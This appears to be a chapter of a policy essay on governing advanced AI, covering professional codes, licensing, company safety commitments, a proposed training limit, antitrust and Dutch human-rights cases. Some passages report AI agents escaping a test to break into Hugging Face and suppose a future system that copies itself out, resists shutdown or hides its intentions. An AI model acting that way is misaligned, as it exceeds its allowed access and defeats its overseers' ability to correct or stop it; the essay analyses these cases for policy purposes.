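Strümke and colleagues take medicine as their model. Doctors can refuse unethical work by citing a publicly known code, and an employer who dismisses one for refusing will have to hire another who follows the same code. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had already argued, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, that AI development lacks four things that make medical codes work.

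The first is a common aim, backed by fiduciary duties, which oblige a professional to put a client's interests first. Doctors and patients, for example, both want the patient to get better. An AI developer has no equivalent of a patient and works for a company whose main duties are to its shareholders. This problem is worse with AGI, because the people at risk would include nearly everyone, and very few of them would be customers.

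AI development also lacks a long professional history. The American Medical Association has been revising its code since 1847, often after serious failures, and the code now contains detailed opinions on many practices. The ACM and IEEE codes are short and theoretical by comparison. AI developers come from many disciplines, with different habits and obligations, and have not been through the same failures.

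Mittelstadt's third point is that medicine has ethics committees, review boards and a stock of decided cases that turn principles into instructions, while AI developers mostly have to work out for themselves what "fair" or "dignified" requires. People who agree on these words can disagree completely about what to build. Terms used in long-term safety have the same weakness. Two engineers could both promise to build a system that is "safe by design" and then reasonably disagree about whether they had done so.

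Doctors answer to malpractice courts and licensing boards, but an engineer expelled by IEEE or ACM can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which having a code on its own had no measurable effect on misconduct. Codes worked only where an organisation made them part of its culture and enforced them.

AI developers don't need a licence, so professional codes don't cover all of them and expulsion carries too little penalty. Breaches are also hard to see, so a disciplinary committee would often struggle to identify who was responsible. Mittelstadt notes that developers may never see the effects of their design choices, that no single person fully understands some systems, and that investigators can rarely trace a fault to one member of a team.

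The payoff table assumes that engineers already agree on which work to refuse. If half of a profession thinks a model is dangerous and the other half thinks it is fine, the code doesn't help the worried half, because the others can do the work with a clear conscience. Experts disagree in this way about advanced AI. A code could avoid this problem by forbidding something easier to recognise, such as releasing a model before outsiders have tested it or concealing a test result.

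Mittelstadt also objects to putting so much weight on individuals, because talking about unethical engineers can distract from companies whose whole business is the problem. Those companies will always constrain the people who work for them. This is a fair criticism of codes as a replacement for law, but it applies less to the proposal from Strümke and colleagues, who say regulation is also necessary and a code should fill the gaps it leaves.

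### Recombinant DNA

Those who want codes first and law later can cite a similar case in molecular biology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1974 many endorsed voluntarily postponing some potentially hazardous experiments. When they met at Asilomar in 1975, they discussed the conditions for going ahead with the research, and no longer whether to do so. *Asilomar Goes Underground* notes that some scientists who were not at the meeting disagreed with this aim.

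In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on the Asilomar discussions. A university that ignored them risked losing its grants, even though they were not a statute. Within about two years, a norm that had depended on goodwill could be enforced through funding.

Cities tried to regulate recombinant DNA research at almost the same time. Ann Arbor, Michigan, was the first, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, became better known for it. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, the Cambridge city council held its first public hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH guidelines came out. James Watson and Paul Berg, two leading biologists, wrote to the mayor because they feared a complete ban. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council adopted a six-month moratorium on the experiments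 and set up a board of nine citizens, who spent five months cross-examining experts on both sides. Early in 1977 the city passed an ordinance that bound every laboratory in Cambridge, including those that took no federal money. Congress considered national bills in the same period but passed none.

The deferral is a good precedent for the view that experts can see a danger early and hold back for a while, though it was short and covered only some experiments. The biologists were a fairly small community who depended on the same funder and wanted to publish their work, so it would have been hard for anyone to profit from cheating without being caught. In the payoff table's terms, coverage and visibility were high. Losing an NIH grant could end a research career, and few of the biologists lost much money by waiting.

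Investors and customers pay for the most advanced AI work, companies keep much of it secret, and a company that delays by a few months can lose its lead. No public funder can stop a large AI company by withdrawing a grant. A government that buys a lot of AI could set conditions in its contracts, but a company with enough other customers could turn the contracts down.

Local law also came quickly in good part because Cambridge could regulate laboratories within the city, and its council treated them as a public health matter for the people living nearby. A town that hosts an AI company could inspect the building, but the people at risk from the company's models may live anywhere. And since the research caused no epidemic, the case can't show whether voluntary restraint would have held if the danger had turned out to be real.

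### Research on human subjects

Law took much longer to follow the profession's norms on medical experiments. After the crimes of Nazi doctors, the Nuremberg Code of 1947 set out principles for research on people. The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, and its members drew on the declaration for their own codes.

None of this stopped a study that the US Public Health Service had been running in Alabama with the Tuskegee Institute since 1932. CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* records that the study initially involved 600 Black men, 399 of whom had syphilis. The researchers did not get the men's informed consent, and told them they were being treated for "bad blood". By the mid-1940s penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers left the men untreated.

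Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, and others raised concerns about the Tuskegee syphilis study in the 1960s. The Centers for Disease Control, which by then ran the study, convened a panel of experts. EBSCO's *Newspaper Breaks Story of Abuses in Tuskegee Syphilis Study* reports that only one panel participant argued for treating the surviving men, while most thought the study should continue. Local medical societies also supported it. Buxtun then leaked the information to a journalist, and Jean Heller of the Associated Press broke the story in July 1972. The study ended that year. Congress held hearings in 1973 and passed the National Research Act in 1974, which made review boards a condition of federal funding for research on people.

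The law therefore came 27 years after the Nuremberg Code and ten years after the Declaration of Helsinki, but only two years after the newspaper story. Congress responded much faster to publicity than it had to the profession's own norms. Legislators who wait for a similar scandal before acting on advanced AI are assuming the first one will be small enough to recover from. For this reason, Strümke and colleagues want AI to become a profession before a crisis. They mention Tuskegee as an event that led the medical profession to refine its codes.

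Tuskegee also counts against medicine as a model, because the doctors involved already belonged to a statutory profession. Nearly every doctor needed a licence, losing it would have ended a career, and the researchers published their results in medical journals, where their colleagues could see what they were doing. The formal conditions for a binding code were in place, but the profession's judgement failed, since the experts the government consulted did not think the study should stop. A code that binds everyone to the profession's view is only as good as that view. If AI developers as a group underestimated a danger, as the AAAI panel may have done in 2009, a strong professional code might make things worse by giving the few who disagreed less room to act.

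A government agency ran the study and defended it, so the case does not favour the state over the profession either. An employee, a reporter and finally a legislature corrected both. This suggests that protecting whistleblowers, as SB 53 partly does, may improve safety more than another set of principles would.

### Making AI development a licensed profession

Some writers would combine law and professional ethics by using law to make a professional code binding. Strümke and colleagues want a mandatory licence for all developers of medium- and high-risk AI systems. National organisations would keep registers of these developers and maintain the code, and a developer who behaved unethically could lose the licence. Legislation would set up this system, but the profession would decide what the code says. If the scheme worked, the code would cover roughly the same share of practitioners as in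 medicine, and the consequences of expulsion would be roughly as serious.

Mittelstadt would start with a narrower group, such as people who develop facial recognition for the police. Mittelstadt finds it odd that societies license many professions that serve the public but not the people who build systems to replace those professions' judgement, but thought stronger accountability was unlikely in the near term because earlier proposals to license computing professionals had little success.

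Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, propose a regulated profession of "AI Architect". A company that wanted to call its product trustworthy would need an accredited architect to certify it, much as a chartered civil engineer certifies a structure. An architect who certified carelessly could face discipline or a court case. This would strengthen the individual architect's position, because the company would need a signature that the architect could not give carelessly without risking their accreditation. Everyone would also be able to see who had signed. A legislature could add such a signature to the risk summaries that SB 53 already requires.

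A company might still look for an architect who will sign something they shouldn't. If it can approach 20, and each has a 10% chance of doing so, the company is as likely to find one as it was with engineers. The regulator could reduce this risk by making companies disclose every architect who had declined to sign, or by assigning architects to companies.

Licensing also loses much of the speed that made professional ethics attractive. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines expect a regulated profession to amend its code quickly, but a legislature must first create the profession, and then somebody has to set up registers, examinations and disciplinary panels. People who favour professional ethics because law is too slow would still have to wait for a law. They might prefer this law to others, because it would not have to describe AGI or predict how it will fail.

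A licensing law would have to define who needs a licence, which is hard. Strümke and colleagues admit that there is no agreed definition of an AI professional. Building a large model takes people who design the training method, collect data, run the computers and test the result, and some of them already belong to other professions. A broad definition would cover thousands of people who have no say over whether a model is safe, while a narrow one could let a company exempt its staff by changing their job titles. Certification by an architect would partly avoid this problem, because the law would need to define only the person who signs, but that person would rely on unlicensed colleagues for the facts.

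Licensing is also hard to enforce across borders. Patients usually see a doctor in their own country, whose licensing board can act on a complaint. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others, so it may respond to strict licensing by moving the work elsewhere. A country could require a licensed professional to sign off on any model sold there, wherever the developer is based. This would give a country with a large market some influence over foreign companies, but not over models they use only internally, where some of the worst long-term dangers might first appear. The World Medical Association is a partial precedent for international standards, since its declarations inform national codes around the world. But it had national medical associations to work through, and AI has no comparable bodies.

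The strongest objection to the argument from general refusal is that a company whose engineer refuses a task may no longer need another engineer. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the company can give the task to a model, which has no licence to lose and refuses only what it has been trained to refuse. Even a code that every human engineer obeyed might then fail to stop the work. Licensing could still reach the smaller number of people who set the models' tasks, review the output and decide when to release it. A register of those people would be easier to keep than one of all AI developers. But many of them are managers or own shares in the company, so they have more to lose by refusing than a salary, and some will be the people whose orders the code was meant to help engineers resist.

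## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

The people who set the models' tasks and decide when to release them work for a handful of companies. When AAAI's panel met in 2008, much of AI research happened in universities, and researchers could discuss norms at a conference. Training one of the strongest models now takes more money and computing power than a university has. In practice, leaving long-term safety to the profession therefore means leaving it to the few companies that can afford such training, and the companies' behavior matters more than their engineers' behavior.

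A company also has more power over the outcome than any of its engineers. A manager can reassign work that one engineer refuses to do, but if the whole company refuses, the work stops there, although a rival may still do it. But the company holds most of the evidence about whether it has kept its promises. AI companies have been making public promises about safety since 2023, and outsiders have begun to check them.

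### The commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's administration. Nine more had joined by the summer of 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find faults (red-teaming) and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments.

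Researchers have since used public evidence to score all 16 companies on what they did. They turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each concrete enough for an outsider to check. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of a little over half. For six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks, so most of the promises were practicable. For five of them, at least one company scored zero. Results were especially poor for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

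These scores measure only what companies disclose, not everything they do. A company might guard its model weights well but say little about it, since the details would help a thief. It might also earn credit for publishing a test and then ignore the result. The low scores are also a little less damning than they look because the commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful than any model on the market in July 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that built no such model had fewer commitments to keep.

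The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, had the six highest scores, all 60% or higher. This is fairly good news for long-term safety, since the danger is most likely to come from those companies. Early signatories also scored higher than late ones. But companies that were already doing most of what they promised had the least to lose by signing early, so the scores don't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour.

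### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that came closer to a substantive limit than any commitment of 2023. The UK government, which organised the summit with South Korea, announced that companies from countries including China and the United Arab Emirates had agreed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. Under the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, it would also monitor whether its precautions kept risks below those thresholds and assign staff and resources to the job. The companies also promised to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

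Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. When METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only twelve companies had published such a policy, so at least eight signatories had not. This was the easiest of the Seoul promises to check, because it only requires looking for a policy on each company's website.

The published policies were also weak by the standards of older industries. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical fields. They scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the policies quantified how much risk the company would tolerate or specified a capability at which it would stop development, so it would be hard to tell whether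 a company had broken its promise about extreme cases.

Some companies have missed promises that were easier to check. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent systems. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team responsible for this research had never received anything near that amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety policy in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

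Other companies have changed their commitments. OpenAI's April 2025 policy lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate, *Time* reported. Anthropic argued that stopping on its own would not help if less careful developers carried on.

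I would not call either change a breach. Both companies announced their changes, and Anthropic's argument is serious. But a safety pledge that holds only while competitors show similar restraint is weakest in a close race, when it matters most. California can now penalise a company for not following its published framework, but the company may still rewrite that framework.

### The White House Accord

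In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a later *New York Times* report that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months earlier, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. The incident and calls from some developers to slow down brought the heads of the leading companies to Washington on 29 September.

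Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the signatories of the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the text of the White House Accord, as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and President Trump. The list doesn't include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Each company promised four layers of "controls and audits", but the text gave no dates. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in early December.

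| Promise | Who checks it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, including any hacking | The company's internal team | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and faults are put right | The external auditor and the board committee | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | The board committee receives its reports | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
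| An independent committee of the board | Nobody named | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The hedge in the last row comes from the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Oddly, the companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to apply, and each company sets its own standards.

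In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects mainly that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had argued earlier, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), that somebody needs to ensure AI companies make decisions in the public interest. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted regulation, "robust legal liability" and an end to the race that makes developers take risks that the public bears.

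The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was friendlier to the framework. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start". The signatories even acknowledge in the text that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

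There is a good argument for starting with voluntary audits. Hardly anyone knows how to audit an AI company yet, and a statute written today would have to specify how to do it. A year of voluntary audits would train some auditors and show which records they need. Defenders of professional ethics also argue for learning before legislating, but the argument is stronger here because the companies have at least promised to let an outsider examine them.

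The history of financial auditing supports Wheeler's view, however. The four layers closely resemble the checks on a large company's accounts: internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had all of them. Its outside auditor also sold it consulting services and had good reason to keep the client happy. Congress responded in 2002 by setting up a public body to inspect auditors. Auditors of AI models also lack the kind of detailed standards that financial auditors had. The Accord calls for an "independent" auditor, but the company chooses it, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public.

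Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce them. When asked about misuse of the models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could act, but he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the Commission is the agency that can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. It would have a reasonable case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but a much weaker one against a company whose controls turned out not to be "robust", since the company never defined the word.

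Courts may also give the promises some force. Someone harmed by a model could cite the Accord as evidence of the care a responsible developer takes, and argue that a company without working controls was negligent. The companies already take lawsuits seriously. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. But lawsuits come after the harm, so they are a weak protection against a catastrophe.

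Developers are still making new pledges. In early December, several agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting in Scotland with King Charles III. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes them as commitments to a "human-centred approach" and names Microsoft among the signatories. A principle that broad would be harder to score than any of the 30 indicators for the 2023 commitments.

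### A common limit on training

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a level of capability that none of them will pass until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. The measure of capability would rest partly on perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at position *i*. Over *N* tokens, its loss is

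*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A better predictor has a lower loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which come from code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. When the loss reached about 0.76, or 47%, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%, and admits to not knowing what they will be.

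A limit of this kind deals with two problems in the case for waiting. It needs no definition of AGI, and it settles in advance what counts as a warning and what developers must do when they see one. They would stop until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to get worse as the loss falls, so the pause would come when it was most useful.

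The limit is hard to measure fairly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. In an invented example, two companies' models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 988. The first splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.76. The second splits it into 1,500 tokens, so its loss per token is 988 ÷ 1,500, or about 0.66. The second company seems to have passed the whole danger zone, while the first hasn't reached it.

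Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this distortion. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a harder problem. Each company measures its loss on its own private code, and one company's code may be easier to predict than another's. A shared test would solve this only if no company could train on it, so an outsider would have to keep the text secret and run the test.

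Kaplan also argued that a cap on perplexity could make development more dangerous. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which limit the industry adopts, but the two scores suggest that perplexity alone would miss substantial differences in capability. Pachocki did propose using it with "other measurements", but did not say which.

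Kaplan's post mentions outside evaluators working inside the companies. The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in OpenAI's essays, and without such checks a common limit would have the same weakness as the Seoul thresholds.

### Slowing down alone

A company that thinks development is too fast can also slow down without waiting for others. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". They did not name anyone outside the company who had verified the pause.

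On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company continued smaller-scale research. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

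A six-week delay is a real setback for a company in this market, and it counts against the view that companies always give in to commercial pressure. The benefit to everyone else may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. A low figure makes sense because rivals did not stop and Anthropic's own researchers kept working. The estimate covers only timing, though, and the delay may still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's next model safer or its weights harder to steal.

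Companies are in much the same position as the engineers who would refuse dangerous work only if their colleagues did too. If all the leading developers had stopped for the same six weeks, the postponement would presumably have been much closer to six weeks. But an agreement to stop together might be illegal.

### Engineers, ethics and antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The leading case on whether safety can excuse such an agreement concerned the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Justice Department sued. The society answered that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, making buildings and bridges less safe.

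In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that a court may ask whether an agreement harms or helps competition, but not whether competition itself is bad for the public. The Court called the society's argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act and said that anyone who wanted an exemption for an industry should ask Congress.

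A common limit on training would look to a court like the 1978 case. Developers would be agreeing to hold back the quality of their products, and they would defend this by arguing that unrestrained competition is dangerous. That may well be true, but under the 1978 decision judges cannot consider the argument.

A limit on training could be narrow and temporary, whereas the engineers' rule restricted discussion of price on every project, however simple. The Court also accepted that some ethical norms help competition, and developers might argue that a common standard helps customers choose because they cannot judge a model's safety for themselves. Much useful cooperation, such as publishing test methods or jointly asking Congress to regulate, is fairly safe under this law. Each company may also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, but the legal risk grows when companies promise each other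 to stop.

Most of the Joint Commitment carries little antitrust risk, because each company makes promises about its own controls. The agreement to meet regularly and formulate updated safety standards is the part most likely to cause legal trouble. The president's signature would not protect the companies if they agreed at those meetings to limit development. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that approval from officials gave oil companies no immunity when Congress had not authorised that approval. A friendly administration may choose not to sue, but state attorneys general, customers and smaller rivals still can, and private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

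No court has ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so the size of the legal risk is a matter of opinion. A company that never wanted a limit can also use the risk as an excuse to avoid one. A statute that removed the risk would at least show which companies were sincere about their commitments.

### What the law would have to permit

Congress has allowed competitors to cooperate before. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that join a government-approved voluntary agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The act would be a doubtful basis for a limit on AI, because it is meant to increase the supply of things the country needs, and a limit would restrict supply.

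A new antitrust exemption could cover agreements on the safety conditions for training and releasing models, and leave prices, pay and the division of customers under ordinary antitrust law. It should also require an agency to approve each agreement and to end it if it stops serving safety. Otherwise, established companies could choose a limit they had already passed and use it to keep newcomers out. Even under a well-drafted exemption, the agreements would bind only developers who chose to join, and would not bind their Chinese competitors.

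Permission to agree also doesn't make companies keep the agreement. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. The American stockbroking industry, for example, has largely regulated itself since 1938, but under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A firm that deals with the public must generally belong to the industry's own regulator, which can fine or expel it, and the Commission must approve most of that regulator's rules.

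An AI version would need mandatory membership for all leading developers, auditors the companies did not choose, and a penalty larger than the profit from releasing a model early. Only Congress could provide all three. Around the time the companies signed the Accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson called a consensus on AI legislation "elusive".

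## Why should law deal first with present harms to human rights?

The US Congress has not agreed on an AI law, and any legislature that takes up the subject has to decide where to begin. The argument for beginning with present harms is that courts already know how to handle many of them. It has four steps:

1. An AI system affects a right that the law already recognises, such as privacy or equal treatment.
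2. Somebody can name the victims.
3. Somebody can show how the system led to the harm.
4. A court can order a remedy, such as compensation or an end to the practice.

A clear danger is marked by a recognised right, named victims, a causal path and a remedy, and a lawsuit needs each of these. Without a recognised right there is no claim, and without a victim there is usually nobody entitled to bring one. Without a causal path, a judge doesn't know whom to hold responsible, and if there is no remedy, winning the case changes nothing. Legislators need much the same information, because a statute has to specify whom it protects, what it protects them from, and who bears the burden.

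Human rights law also has a test for when a government may restrict a right such as privacy. The restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim, as OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize “ethics” over human rights?* explains. Courts have decided many cases on what those terms mean. Ethics guidelines tend to use words like "fairness", which has many interpretations according to the European Union's own guidelines, so it is hard to say when a company has done too little to reduce bias.

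Two Dutch cases, both about software that governments used to look for fraud, show how the argument works in practice. Neither fits the four marks exactly.

### SyRI

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Earlier versions had existed for years before parliament gave it a legal basis from January 2014. Public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to link their files on the people in a neighbourhood. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property and housing.

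The system gave a person points for each risk indicator it found, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a fixed cut-off. Inspectors then checked the flagged cases and issued a "risk report" on people who seemed worth investigating. The government could keep a report for two years and did not have to tell the person about it.

Several civil society groups and two well-known writers sued the state in March 2018. On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

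Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with the recognised right to private life and disagreed only about whether the state could justify it. The court agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need. But it held that the law did not strike a fair balance, mainly because nobody outside the government could check how the system selected people.

It was harder to identify victims. The court rejected the two writers' claims because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data, and they had little way to show it because the government did not inform people individually. The case went ahead because Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the public. The court counted five projects since the law took effect, all in what officials called problem districts. DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020)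 reported that four local authorities had used the system. The court did not say how many residents were affected, and none of the claimants had been harmed by a false report.

It was also only partly clear how the system could cause harm. The state kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the court could not tell whether the system discriminated. The court counted this secrecy against the state. It also found a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for example against people with low incomes or an immigrant background, but did not find that this had happened to anyone.

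The court ruled that the SyRI provisions were not binding on the groups that sued or the people they represented, but it refused to order the state to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected. The government did not appeal. Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020) reports that Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty and human rights, called the ruling a strong precedent and one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped a welfare authority from using digital technology in this way.

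SyRI is often the first example people give of law protecting rights against an algorithm, yet it had only two of the four marks, a right and a remedy. The court acted because the legislation had too few safeguards against abuse, without waiting for an injured person to come forward. That is rather encouraging for people who want law to address less certain dangers, but how far into the future this reasoning can extend depends on what human rights law requires states to do about future risks.

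### The childcare benefits scandal

The victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were easy to find. The state pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For years the tax authority demanded the whole allowance back from parents who had made small mistakes, such as failing to pay a minor part of the cost themselves, and treated many of them as fraudsters. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality.

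The government at first estimated that the scandal had affected about 26,000 parents, and it has since recognised more than 40,000 people as victims. Rights to equal treatment, data protection and a fair procedure were at stake. Parents also had letters from the tax authority stopping their payments or demanding money, so there was no doubt that its decisions had led to their debts. It is harder to work out how much the model contributed. It influenced who came under suspicion, but officials and the rules they followed turned mistakes on forms into ruinous debts.

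A court could have ordered a remedy early on. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to around 300 families who used the same childminding agency, and some of them went to court. But the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, had accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law, and kept to it until October 2019. The National Ombudsman had criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families in 2017.

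A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021. It offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. In December 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data about nationality.

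So tens of thousands of people suffered a harm with all four marks, and the law was one of its causes. A court can act on a harm with these marks, but judges may still read a statute as leaving them no choice. The scandal is a good reason to improve the law on present harms. But the two-track position also needs some confidence that law deals well with clear harms, and the scandal gives less support for that.

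### Loss of control over a future system

Suppose that some years from now an AI system copies itself out of its developer's computers and resists every attempt to shut it down, and many people die as a result.

The right to life is among the best-established rights, but nobody can name the victim of an AI catastrophe before it happens, because the threat is to everyone. The Hague court turned away two people whose data the government might have processed under a system that already existed. Someone who fears that a system not yet built might kill them would have a much weaker claim. They also couldn't show the causal path, since experts disagree about how such a system would escape, or whether it would. Compensation after a catastrophe might be impossible, and although a court could in principle order a developer to stop beforehand, it would need to know which developer and what to forbid.

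The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a small loss of control that has already happened.

| | Recognised right | Named victims | Causal path | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Private life | None individually, so groups sued | Partly hidden by a secret risk model | Court disapplied the rules in 2020 |
| Childcare benefits | Equal treatment, data protection, fair procedure | More than 40,000 people | Clear for the officials' decisions, less so for the model | Compensation and fines, after years of delay |
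| Hugging Face break-in | Security of a company's computers | Hugging Face | Agents known, OpenAI's fault in dispute | California is asking for one |
| Future loss of control | Life | None in advance | Unknown | Doubtful before the event, perhaps useless after it |

The break-in has more of the marks than SyRI did, except that the party with the clearest grievance is a company and the right at stake barely counts as a human right. This helps the argument for starting with present harms. If control fails in small ways first, each failure will produce a victim, a record of what went wrong and a court case, which lawmakers can learn from before anything worse happens.

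The reply is that a harm that arrives all at once never shows the four marks beforehand. A system capable of hiding its intentions might behave well until it could carry them out, leaving no small failures to learn from. Nobody knows whether to expect sudden harm or smaller failures first. The July agents were clumsy enough for outsiders to catch, but that is little evidence of how more capable successors would behave. The four marks measure how good the evidence for a danger is, and a danger can be grave while that evidence is still poor.

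### Ethics washing

Some human rights advocates also want law first because they suspect that companies or governments adopt ethical principles to look responsible and put off binding rules, a practice called "ethics washing". This can happen without anyone breaking a promise, because a person who disagrees with a company's idea of fairness has nowhere to complain. OpenGlobalRights suggests that competition between Europe, the United States and China made governments prefer the softer language of ethics, because they did not want to hold back innovation.

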